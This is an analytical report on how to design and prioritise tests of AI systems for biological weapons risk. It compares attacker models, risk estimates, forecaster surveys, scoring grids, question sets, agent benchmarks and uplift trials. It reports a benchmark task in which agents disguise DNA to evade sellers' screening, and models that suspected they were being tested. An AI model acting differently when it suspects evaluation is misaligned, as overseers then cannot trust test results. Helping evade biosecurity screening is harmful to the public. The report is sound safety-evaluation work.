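Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) uses a simple mathematical model to compare the two groups. (Nelson also co-wrote the article with Hersman.) In the model, an attacker has to get through a series of steps, and more powerful attackers (roughly, those with more resources) are more likely to succeed at each. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, staying low for weak attackers, then climbing steeply and levelling off. The number of attackers falls sharply as power increases, so weak ones vastly outnumber strong ones.

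If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all of them is the product of the chances of success at each step. The table below uses invented figures to compare 1,000 amateurs with one expert team. Each amateur has a 20% chance of success at each step, except where the table shows a different figure, and the team always has a 90% chance. Everyone tries once.

| Situation | Expected successes among 1,000 amateurs | Expected successes for one expert team |
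|---|---|---|
| Five steps | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Three steps | 8 | 0.73 |
| Five steps, with AI raising the amateurs' chance to 40% at each | 10.2 | 0.59 |
| Five steps, with amateurs certain to pass four but having a 1 in 10,000 chance at the fifth | 0.1 | 0.59 |

With five steps, the expert team is a bigger danger than all the amateurs combined. If there are two fewer steps, or if the amateurs' chance of success at each step doubles, the amateurs together become more than ten times as dangerous as the team. In the last row, the team is again the bigger danger because a single very hard step stops nearly all the amateurs.

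Sandberg and Nelson reach the same conclusions in general form. In their model, the culprit behind an attack would usually be a powerful attacker, but weaker attackers can quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of steps falls. When the steps are unequal, the hardest one limits people most. The model compares possible culprits after assuming that an attack has occurred, so it doesn't estimate how likely an attack is. It also makes the strong assumption that success at one step is independent of success at the others. An amateur who manages one difficult step is probably more talented than average and more likely to manage the next, so multiplying the steps' probabilities may underestimate what the best amateurs could do.

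Montague thinks the hardest step by far is finding out whether a new organism will spread in the real world. Spread depends too much on people and their surroundings for anyone to calculate it from the organism's design, however capable the AI. Montague concludes that only a well-resourced group that means to do harm could produce a new agent capable of global catastrophe. If so, testers should worry much less about novices and accidents.

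The argument covers only *new* agents. Montague treats smallpox, which is already known to spread, as an exception, but expects that governments could probably contain it with existing vaccines and experience. The Johns Hopkins centre puts the return of extinct viruses among its first concerns, so the two disagree about how far to rely on that response. A suite's designers can't be sure who is right, but wrongly leaving such viruses out would do much more harm than wrongly including them.

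### What each choice puts first

If novices are the main worry, language models and agents should be tested first. The most useful tests would cover the practical obstacles that stop novices, and would compare the system's help with what a novice could find online. They would mostly concern existing pathogens, since a novice is unlikely to design a new one. A system that explains all the easy steps well may add very little danger if the hardest step remains as hard as before. Agents that carry out several steps deserve special attention because they could reduce the number of steps the user has to complete, which is the change that helps weak attackers most in Sandberg and Nelson's model.

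A suite built around experts would start with biological AI models, agents that can operate them, and the design capabilities in Category 2. Textbook questions would be nearly useless, since an expert already knows the answers or where to find them. The fair comparison is with an expert who has ordinary professional software, so testers would need to recruit scarce specialists.

It is harder to decide how testing should account for states. Hersman and Nelson say that testers neglect them, while CNAS (2024), another Washington think tank, considers large-scale biological attacks by states unlikely in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. Holding back a model would probably constrain a state less than it would a small group, because a state could train its own.

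A state programme can be dangerous even if the state never decides to attack. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID-19, says in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) that he worries most about an accidental release from a deliberate programme. Such a programme would involve experts, which is a reason to test advanced design capabilities. The risk of an accident also strengthens the case for starting with agents that spread, since they can travel far beyond the site of a release.

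A shared suite can cover different kinds of user for different systems. OpenAI's early safety framework, which Pannu and colleagues quote, covered both experts who develop new threats and anyone who makes known ones. Designers could start with novice-level tests for language models, expert-level tests for biological AI models, and both for AI agents. They would still have to divide the money between the two levels, and the right division could change quickly if AI agents began to carry out steps that used to stop amateurs.

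## How can capabilities be scored and ranked?

To reserve their most expensive tests for the most dangerous capabilities, designers need a way to compare capabilities. Researchers have tried three methods. In a risk model, they break an attack into steps, estimate each one and multiply the estimates to get a yearly probability of an epidemic and an expected number of deaths. In a forecasting survey, they ask people how likely an epidemic would become if AI had a particular capability. In a scoring grid, they score each tool or capability on how much harm it could do and how hard it would be to misuse, then convert the scores into a rank or a colour.

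### A model of a lone attacker

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025), of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, set out to convert capability test results into estimates of risk. He picked one narrow scenario, in which a person or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or organisation, builds a virus and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He chose these attackers partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves AI the most room to improve their chances. Because his risk model leaves out states, larger groups and agents that don't spread, he suggests treating his estimates as a lower bound on the total risk.

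Righetti identifies three technical barriers that make such attacks very unlikely at present. For each, he describes a test result that would show that AI had lowered it:

- **Virus discovery** means finding a virus that would really spread between people. AI would have lowered this barrier if expert red-teamers produced a design that most members of a government-appointed panel thought comparable to COVID-19.
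- **Laboratory skill** means being able to build the virus. The sign would be a randomised trial in which AI enabled 10 percentage points more science graduates to complete a virus-building exercise within three months.
- **Operations** covers everything outside the laboratory work, such as obtaining materials and avoiding detection. The sign would be that graduates with AI could write an attack plan that a similar panel scored at 7 out of 9. In an earlier RAND study, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

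Righetti rates the first two barriers as hard and the third as medium. The laboratory trial would have 100 participants, and the comparison group would have access to the internet and AI models of roughly 2023 quality. If the groups were equal in size, a rise from 1% to 11% would mean about one success in one group and five or six in the other. Even if the system made no difference, seven successes would split at least as unevenly as one to six about one time in nine. A single trial of this size therefore could not settle whether a system had crossed the threshold, though Righetti does ask that another group be able to replicate the result.

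The model itself has six parameters:

- *A* is the number of people who have a given level of education and enough money for the equipment.
- *L* is the share of them who could build a known virus in a working laboratory.
- *O* is the share of those who would also succeed outside the laboratory.
- *R* is the share who would actually set out to do it in a given year.
- *E* is the chance that a release would grow into an epidemic.
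- *D* is the number of deaths if it did.

Multiplying all six gives the expected deaths per year. Righetti calculates this separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates"), and everyone else with the money.

Righetti's evidence is best for *A*, which he works out from American degree statistics, and for *D*, which he bases on natural pandemics. The experts he interviewed disagreed strongly about *L*. Some thought that even a biologist with a PhD would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought that most novices could succeed with online courses. Persistence matters a lot. Righetti estimates that about a third of would-be attackers who put in a month of work would last three months, and only 8% would last a year. Forecasts he collected imply that most of the science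 graduates who could succeed today would keep going for at least a year. An AI system would therefore have to help beginners a great deal in their first few months to make many more of them dangerous.

*R* is the hardest to estimate, because plots that fail or are abandoned may never become public. The public record contains about eight American incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people who intend to use it is above ten a year, about 30 times the public rate. *E* is also uncertain. Righetti multiplies three rough guesses to get 16%, which he rounds to 20%.

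### Working through the arithmetic

One parameter needs checking first. Righetti's summary tables describe *O* as the share of people who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", and give 67% for PhD biologists and 26% for the other groups. Read literally, trained biologists would get caught far more often than amateurs. But he defines *O* elsewhere as a success rate, and argues that biologists do better because they have a more plausible cover. The totals agree with this reading. If 67% and 26% are success rates, about 124,000 people could carry out the work today. If they are failure rates, the number is about 306,000. Righetti reports 89,000, so *O* must be the rate of success and the label is a mistake. (One of his tables also has 33% where the others have 26%.)

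With that settled, his rounded figures for the world before AI lowers any barrier look like this:

| | PhD biologists | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money (*A*) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could build the virus (*L*) | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Would succeed outside the laboratory (*O*) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People who could do both | 20,100 | 52,000 | 52,000 |
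| Would try in a given year (*R*) | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Annual chance of a release | 0.60% | 0.16% | 0.05% |

The last row adds up to 0.81%. Multiplying this by *E* (20%) gives a 0.16% annual chance of an epidemic, and multiplying that by *D* (2.5 million deaths) gives about 4,100 expected deaths a year. This is an average over a very long period, in which nearly every year would have no deaths and very rare years would have a great many.

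Righetti's headline estimates are a 0.15% chance of an epidemic (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) and 2,000 deaths (146 to 35,000). His chance of an epidemic matches the hand calculation, but his death figure is half as large. They differ because he uses a computer to draw a random value for each parameter from its plausible range, multiply the values, and repeat this 100,000 times, while the hand calculation multiplies single numbers. Each headline figure is the median of the results.

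However, the 2.5 million figure for *D* is a mean. If an epidemic were equally likely to kill 100,000, 1 million or 10 million people, the median would be 1 million, but the mean would be 3.7 million because the worst case raises the mean. Righetti's range for *D* runs from 100,000 to 10 million, and if it is skewed as he assumes, its median is close to 1 million. Using 1 million in the hand calculation gives about 1,600 deaths, much closer to his 2,000. Smaller gaps remain because some of his other central values are also above their medians, and because the median of a total generally differs from the sum of the medians.

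Someone weighing the cost of a safeguard against the lives it might save would normally want the mean rather than the median. If the simulated totals are skewed in the same way as most of the inputs, their mean is about four times the median of 2,000, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year. A reader who takes 2,000 to be the long-run average would then undervalue safeguards.

### What happens when AI lowers two of the barriers?

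Righetti then supposes that AI passes his laboratory and operational thresholds and that nobody adds safeguards. The number of people who could carry out the work rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0% (interval 0.15% to 13%), and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 (interval 1,200 to 305,000).

He reaches this result by changing several estimates at once. The next table shows the changes one after another, using the same rounded figures as before.

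| Change | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Others' laboratory success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.57% |
| PhD biologists' laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.69% |
| Twice as many graduates and others try | 1.14% |

The laboratory trial would measure only the first of these changes, which triples the risk. Righetti adds the next two because AI that can teach graduates would probably help other people too. The last is his guess that more people would try if they knew AI had improved their chances. It accounts for almost half of the total rise, and no test of an AI system could confirm it. Its effect also depends on the other changes, since doubling the number of graduates and others who try would raise the annual chance by only 0.04 percentage points if their success rates stayed as they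 are today.

Operational help doesn't appear in the table because *O* stays the same. Righetti expects AI planning to raise *O*, but he also expects the newcomers to be less able than the few who can do the laboratory work today, which would lower it. He assumes the two effects cancel out. That may be reasonable for estimating the total, but it hides how much the operational barrier matters by itself. He suggests a success rate of about 20% for novices in general. If the newcomers had that rate without AI planning, the final figure would be about 0.9% instead of 1.1%. On this rough estimate, laboratory help matters much more than operational help, though the gap between 20% and 26% is small compared with his uncertainty about *O*.

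The model also helps compare the risk from novices and experts. PhD biologists make up about a sixth of the capable people in the first table but account for about three-quarters of the risk, because Righetti thinks they are ten times as likely as science graduates to try. Once AI has lowered the two barriers, science graduates account for about 60% of the risk.

Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model in March and April 2025 and gave their own estimates. Their medians were somewhat lower, with the annual chance of an epidemic at 0.1%, rising to 0.6%, and expected deaths at 2,000, rising to 8,000. This is weaker support than it seems, because the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning, and his numbers may have influenced theirs. Individual answers also varied widely, and in several cases two reviewers' 90% ranges for the same parameter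 didn't overlap.

### Asking forecasters directly

A survey avoids the need to estimate every step. The largest on this subject is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people who had done very well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 knew both fields.

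The experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised their estimates for 13 hypothetical scenarios, each with language models reaching a particular capability by early 2026. The median expert estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

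A fivefold rise is large, but forecasts like these are hard to turn into a ranking. The experts' median was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. This was slightly lower than their median if AI scored highly on a set of virology questions, even though it would be a far more alarming development. Perhaps the experts saw the virology score as a sign of broad ability, or perhaps the difference is noise. Either way, a designer who ranked the two capabilities by these figures would put the written test above the ability to make the virus.

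Another limitation is that the experts' conditional forecasts show how worried they would be on seeing a test result, rather than how much harm that one capability would do. If AI matched top virologists by early 2026, it would also have improved quickly at many other things, and the experts may have been forecasting the effect of all of them.

Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level after 2030, but o3's score met it in April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio. Experts who misjudge the pace of AI this badly could rank a capability last because it seems remote, just before a new model acquires it.

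The survey also covered safeguards. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make the virus, the median fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A ranking of capabilities without safeguards can therefore differ from a ranking of the risks that remain with safeguards in place, and a suite's designers should state which ranking they are using.

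The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* later compared participants' predictions of Hong's laboratory trial with the actual result. The superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the result, most participants slightly lowered their forecasts of a large outbreak, and their answers moved closer together. A panel that ranks capabilities for a shared suite should probably include both skilled forecasters and people who know biology, although predicting a trial is much easier than predicting an epidemic.

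Participants in the follow-up also thought that if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would double. In Righetti's model, raising the laboratory success of science graduates and others fivefold, and changing nothing else, multiplies the risk by 2.0. The agreement is encouraging, but the two methods are not independent, because Righetti used the institute's survey when choosing his estimates and his five forecaster reviewers had taken part in it.

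Their starting figures, 0.15% and 0.3%, also measure different risks. Righetti's figure covers epidemics that lone attackers cause deliberately and that kill more than 10,000 people. The survey's figure covers only epidemics that kill more than 100,000, but it includes other human causes, such as laboratory accidents.

### Scoring grids

Neither method would be practical for hundreds of biological AI models. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, built the Global Risk Index to sort such tools more quickly. They assessed 57 advanced tools for dangerous capabilities and possible misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 were "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 were "Amber", meaning they warranted case-by-case follow-up.

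The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites more results from what appears to be the same analysis. The researchers found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, so the 57 were about 5% of the total. The review says 61.5% of the potentially dangerous tools were fully open-source, which is consistent with 8 of the 13 red tools. The analysis found no correlation between how useful a tool might be for misuse and how easy it was to obtain, so an assessor has to look at both.

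The index ranks tools rather than capabilities, but what the red tools do can still help a suite's designers rank capabilities. Several of these tools predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. Pannu's team also considered designing variants that evade immunity the only fully realized capability on its list. Because two groups working separately reached a similar concern, immune escape is a good candidate for an early test.

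RAND has also tried to score capabilities more directly. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary, RAND's *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design* (2026) uses a grid that rates biological changes by how severe they could be and how much technical ability someone would need to make them. The grid covers five functions of viruses, including which hosts they can infect and how they spread. These functions resemble some of the categories in the American policy that Pannu's team used, so a suite sorted by function could adopt such scores with little change.

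People often combine the two axes of a grid by multiplying the scores, which can give badly wrong results. The scores are *ordinal*, meaning they show order but not distance. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. The table shows three invented capabilities, each scored from 1 to 5 for severity and for ease of misuse. In the last two columns, a capability that scores 1 on both axes has a harm of 1.

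| Capability | Severity | Ease | Product | Harm if each severity step means ×10 and each ease step ×2 | Harm if each severity step means ×2 and each ease step ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 2 | 10 | 20,000 | 160 |
| Y | 4 | 3 | 12 | 4,000 | 800 |
| Z | 3 | 4 | 12 | 800 | 4,000 |

Multiplying the scores ties Y and Z for first place and puts X last, but the true ranking depends on the size of the steps, which the scores don't show. If each step up in severity means ten times as many deaths, X is five times as dangerous as Y and 25 times as dangerous as Z. If the steps in ease are the large ones instead, the order is reversed. Adding the scores doesn't help, since all three capabilities get 7.

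Multiplying the scores also compresses differences in risk. The highest possible product on this grid is 25 times the lowest, while Righetti's 90% interval for deaths in a single scenario spans a factor of 240. The worst pandemics are thousands of times worse than mild ones, so a product of small whole numbers will usually give severity too little weight.

On a grid, a capability that scores higher than another on both axes ranks above it, whatever the steps mean. To compare other pairs, designers could define each step in advance, for instance by saying that every extra point of severity means ten times as many deaths. This would be a rough risk model, and they would have to defend its numbers. They could also keep the two scores separate and let decision-makers see that one capability is worse but harder to achieve. Broad bands like red and amber avoid false precision within a band, but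 two nearly identical tools can still fall into different bands.

Any grid for AI tools will also age quickly. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, called for structured monitoring of such tools. RAND is now building a continuously updated successor to the index, the Risk Index Observatory. It will eventually search the web for new tools, and a specialised language model will read their technical descriptions and help with a first screening before experts review them. RAND will publish summaries and give trusted governments more detail. It will also offer developers a calculator for estimating the risk of their own tools, though it stresses that the calculator won't certify a tool as safe.

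This should keep the list much more current, and the people running a shared suite could use it to decide which new models to test. But a technical description covers only what the developer chose to write down, so a first screening based on descriptions could miss a capability that nobody had noticed. Discovering such capabilities is one of the main reasons for testing.

### Does any ranking survive the uncertainty?

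Righetti's estimates can be useful for ranking despite their wide intervals, because a ranking needs only the ratio between two estimates, and much of the uncertainty is common to both. Expected deaths could be anywhere from 146 to 35,000 a year today and from 1,200 to 305,000 once AI has lowered two barriers, so the ranges overlap a great deal. But if Righetti has overestimated the deadliness of epidemics tenfold, both estimates fall tenfold, and the second is still seven times the first.

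The shared uncertainty no longer cancels out when two capabilities affect different parameters. Laboratory help mainly changes *L*, while virus discovery changes *E* and *D*. For virus discovery, Righetti raises *E* from 20% to 30% and *D* from 2.5 million to 10 million deaths. The table compares his results with the medians of his six expert reviewers.

| | Today | Laboratory and operational barriers lowered | All three barriers lowered |
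|---|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic: Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 1.3% |
| Annual chance of an epidemic: expert reviewers | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Expected deaths a year: Righetti | 2,000 | 14,000 | 52,000 |
| Expected deaths a year: expert reviewers | 5,000 | 7,000 | 68,000 |

Righetti and the experts rank the capabilities in the same order by how much they raise the chance of an epidemic. He estimates that laboratory and operational help multiply that chance by seven, the experts estimate three, and both find that virus discovery adds relatively little. They disagree about deaths. Righetti estimates that laboratory and operational help multiply deaths by seven and virus discovery by a little under four. The experts' figures are about 1.4 and almost ten, which reverses his ranking and puts virus discovery first by a wide margin. Their figures are medians from only six people answering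 separate questions, so no single expert necessarily holds the full set of estimates.

Comparing these multipliers is safer than comparing the numbers of extra deaths, which depend on the order of the barriers. In Righetti's estimates, virus discovery adds 38,000 deaths a year, compared with 12,000 for the other two barriers, because it comes last, when many more people are already able to build a virus. If it came first, the same multiplier would add only about 5,400.

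Designers can also check a ranking by changing a doubtful estimate and seeing whether the order changes. For example, Righetti's reviewers disagreed about whether people with technical training are more likely to turn to terrorism or less. If PhD biologists were no more likely to try than science graduates are today, laboratory and operational help would multiply the risk by about 17 instead of seven. Help for novices in the laboratory would then be even more important than Righetti thinks, so its high rank doesn't depend on assuming that PhD biologists are more likely to try.

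A suite's designers could reasonably put laboratory help and virus discovery in a top group without ranking one above the other. They could put operational help below that group, but more tentatively, because Righetti's model barely separates its effect from that of laboratory help. They should be suspicious of any list that ranks 20 capabilities from first to last. Capabilities that mainly help states or larger groups would need a separate model, since Righetti's excludes those attackers.

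More laboratory trials would narrow the range for *L*. Righetti expects *R* to be harder to estimate, but notes that government agencies may hold private information about who has tried to make such weapons. If governments joined a shared suite, even a rough range for *R* based on that information would improve the ranking in a way that further tests of AI systems could not.

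## What can each kind of test show, and what does it cost?

Two of Righetti's thresholds depend on a laboratory trial and a panel's verdict on attack plans, because both tests are closer than a quiz to what an attacker would have to do. Both also cost far more. A developer can ask a new model hundreds of written questions without recruiting anyone, whereas Hong's trial took more than 22,000 hours of paid work.

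Cheap tests are generally better at ruling danger out, and expensive ones at confirming it. A model that can't answer questions about an experiment is unlikely to guide a beginner through it, but a model that answers them well may still be a poor guide. Failing a cheap test doesn't always rule danger out, because a model can fail for reasons that have little to do with its ability.

### Question sets

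SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, a widely used question set. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, it has 322 questions on troubleshooting, a skill that people can't learn from textbooks alone. About three dozen experts each answered part of it, and they averaged 22%.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave the same test to beginners, with and without language models. Scores for two models working alone come from *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model.)

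| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Beginners with only the internet | 5% |
| Experts without AI | 22% |
| Beginners with language models from mid-2025 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 48% |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 57% |

Hindustan Times puts the leading models of spring 2026 between 55% and 61%, about level with teams of top virologists.

These percentages come from stricter marking than in an ordinary exam. Zhang and colleagues explain that each question on tests of this kind lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones. On a question with five statements, an expert who judges each one correctly 74% of the time would get all five right only 22% of the time (0.74⁵). Someone who judges each one correctly 90% of the time would score 59%. The large gap between experts and models may therefore reflect a much smaller difference in how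 often each is right about a single statement.

On a 322-question test, a score near 58% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so a difference of two or three points between models is weak evidence that one is better than the other.

Most of the work comes before the first model is tested. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so getting one expert answer to each of the 322 questions takes about 80 to 160 hours, plus the time specialists spend writing them. After that, testing another model needs little more than computing time.

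A high score shows that a model has specialist knowledge and can apply it to a problem that someone has described well. But an expert wrote that description, and a beginner whose experiment has failed may not notice the detail that matters or know the word for it.

A low score is reassuring only if the testers drew out the model's best performance, which is harder to judge with the newest models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that outputs from Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. A score alone won't show whether a model responded differently because it recognised a test.

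### Automated tasks for agents

Because an agent can know how to do something and still fail to do it, *ABC-Bench* has agents produce work that a program can check. In one task, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a laboratory could order and join together. In another, it tries to disguise a sequence from DNA sellers' safety checks. In the third, it writes instructions for a laboratory robot.

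The ABC-Bench paper sets out seven principles for such tests. A test should measure capabilities that could do harm while publishing as little hazardous information as possible, and it should run models as agents with suitable tools. The tasks should be varied and follow the steps of a pathway to harm. Scoring should be fast and reproducible, and testers need a precisely defined human comparison. ABC-Bench meets some of these principles better than others. It has only three tasks, and the paper acknowledges that an agent can do most of the work by writing code.

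Participants in the human comparison had a doctorate in biology or similar experience, and at least two years of programming experience. Each had up to five hours per task. The table compares them with eight models. A score of 1 means an answer met every criterion.

| Task | Experts' average | Lowest model score | Highest model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing pieces of DNA | 0.33 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
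| Evading sellers' checks | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Programming a robot | 0.20 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

The paper's main finding is that every model beat the median expert on every task. On the first task, at least, the median expert was easy to beat. Five of the 12 experts matched or beat the weakest models, scoring at least 0.70. For the average to be only 0.33, the other seven must have scored close to zero. Some of those experts probably knew the biology but struggled with the format. The designers say an expert would normally use a dedicated design tool, or work by hand, instead of writing a script.

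The finding also cannot cover every model on the second task. Three of the eight refused it every time and another refused more than 90% of the time, which leaves four with usable scores. ABC-Bench leaves refusals out of the average, so Claude Opus 4.6's perfect 1.00 on the first task is based on fewer than half of its attempts. Zhang and colleagues counted a model's refusal as zero in one of their tests, and under that rule Opus 4.6 would have scored below 0.5.

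ABC-Bench also tested the robot task in a real laboratory. A person showed an older model, o4-mini-high, photographs of the robot and passed on any error messages until the script ran. All three attempts produced the right DNA, a better record than in simulation. ABC-Bench suggests that the model may not always have checked its own work in the simulator. A poor automated score can therefore understate what a model would achieve with a little human help.

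The experts spent 175 hours on the tasks and earned $200 for each one they finished, or roughly $7,000 in all, which is cheap for a comparison with humans. The designers think early feedback might have improved the experts' scores. A high score from an agent is good evidence that a user no longer needs the programming skill for that step, but it provides little evidence about the steps done away from a computer.

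### People working on a computer, with and without AI

Zhang and colleagues measured uplift by giving people eight sets of questions and tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and parts of ABC-Bench. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, with science backgrounds and some programming experience, usually did one long task each, either with AI or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

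The paper reports that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", which appears to be a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). An odds ratio of 4.16 would raise accuracy from 5% to 18%, which fits the paper's statement that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with AI were therefore about three and a half times as accurate, but still got most answers wrong. On this reading, the confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87 corresponds to an accuracy between 12% and 27%.

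The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The comparison probably favors the novices, because the experts had at most half an hour per question, while the novices were meant to have ample time. The result is still striking because the novices had almost no training in the subject.

On most tests, the best model scored higher alone than novices who could use several models. On molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. About half the participants with AI expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers, and a novice has little basis for choosing between them. Testers who know only a model's own score can therefore overestimate how well a novice would do with it.

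AI made no clear difference on one task, a long virology design problem. Novices with only the internet scored 58%, and those with AI scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper. If so, much of AI's help on such problems comes from finding the right source. But they also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence.

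According to the study's abstract, 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The main text describes them only as giving no indication of difficulty, which is weaker evidence than an explicit report.

A large gap between the groups in such a study shows that AI helps beginners with problems on paper. A small gap can mean that the internet alone was good enough, or that participants used the AI badly. Since only ten people did all the written work, their personal habits could have strongly affected the results.

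### Written plans

In some studies, people write a plan for all or part of an attack, and specialists judge whether it would work. The best-known early example is RAND's 2024 study, which found no significant benefit from using language models. Its participants used public models that often refused to help, so the study shows little about those models' full capability and almost nothing about that of today's models.

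Anthropic ran a trial of this kind in 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of eight to ten people who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the other six developers it compared.

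Anthropic has also run trials with people who already knew the subject. The results were less dramatic than the "striking leap in scores" that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes on many tests. According to Hindustan Times, biologists with doctorates who used AI worked faster and wrote better protocols for difficult virology work than those with only the internet. Their average mark was reportedly 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without. But every protocol contained at least one critical error that would have made it fail in a real laboratory.

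*Section 2* gives the average number of critical errors as 4.3 with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. If errors fell on protocols at random, about one protocol in 700 would have no critical errors at an average of 6.6, and about one in 70 at an average of 4.3. Removing a third of the errors would therefore make a workable protocol ten times as likely, though still rare. Real errors probably cluster in the work of weaker participants, so workable protocols should be somewhat more common than this. An average mark hides this effect, which is a good reason for a shared suite to report critical errors separately. The counts are noisy, though, since the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than Opus 4.6.

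A separate trial asked experts for a detailed plan involving a catastrophic agent. The graders found no plan that was likely to succeed and to which Mythos had contributed a lot. One grader noted that Mythos had suggested steps that would guarantee failure. When an expert proposed an idea that couldn't work, the model often elaborated on it encouragingly.

The blogger thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes results from an expert trial of the models announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Participants had 16 hours to work on a scenario about either rare-earth metals or viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with an estimate of 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in time without the model.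 But no report from any of these trials scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

If the participants used all 16 hours, or two working days, the graders' estimate implies that Mythos 5.2 made them about seven and a half times as fast. The graders made this judgement afterwards, and a comparison group would have been better evidence. The estimate also suggests that speed and feasibility can improve at very different rates. A developer could see speed nearly double from one model to the next while feasibility stayed low.

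Which of the two matters more depends on the threshold. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the previous model, explains that Anthropic already treats several models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. The open question is whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed them up. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 hasn't reached that level, but complains that nobody knows what result would have changed Anthropic's decision. A trial supports a decision much better when the developer has said beforehand what result would change it.

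This kind of trial takes fairly little time if experts agree to take part. Thirty-two people working for 16 hours each is 512 hours, about a fortieth of the time Hong's participants spent. A low feasibility score is also more reassuring than a low quiz score, because experts were there to correct the model's mistakes. But a real programme would have months to improve its plan. A high score would mean only that the graders believed a plan could work, since no one could ethically try it.

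### Laboratory trials

In a laboratory trial, people do the work with harmless materials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had three days to get bacteria to make a harmless protein. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. An expert helped anyone who got stuck, and people who failed could start again.

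Three of the five people with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. After second attempts, four people with AI and three without had finished. A laboratory test confirmed the protein for only three of those with AI and two of those without, so the final difference was one person.

The pilot was more useful for what the researchers observed. In early sessions, they used a version of ChatGPT with video and voice, and it kept telling people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. Switching to o1 seemed to fix this, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

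Hong's trial had 15 times as many participants and also found a difference of one person between its groups. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate, so the trial did not show that AI was useless.

The separate tasks give slightly more information. In the cell culture task, which required keeping human cells alive and growing, 69% of people succeeded with AI and 55% without. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than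 the planned comparison. The estimate suggests that mid-2025 models gave novices some help at most, and probably didn't triple their chances.

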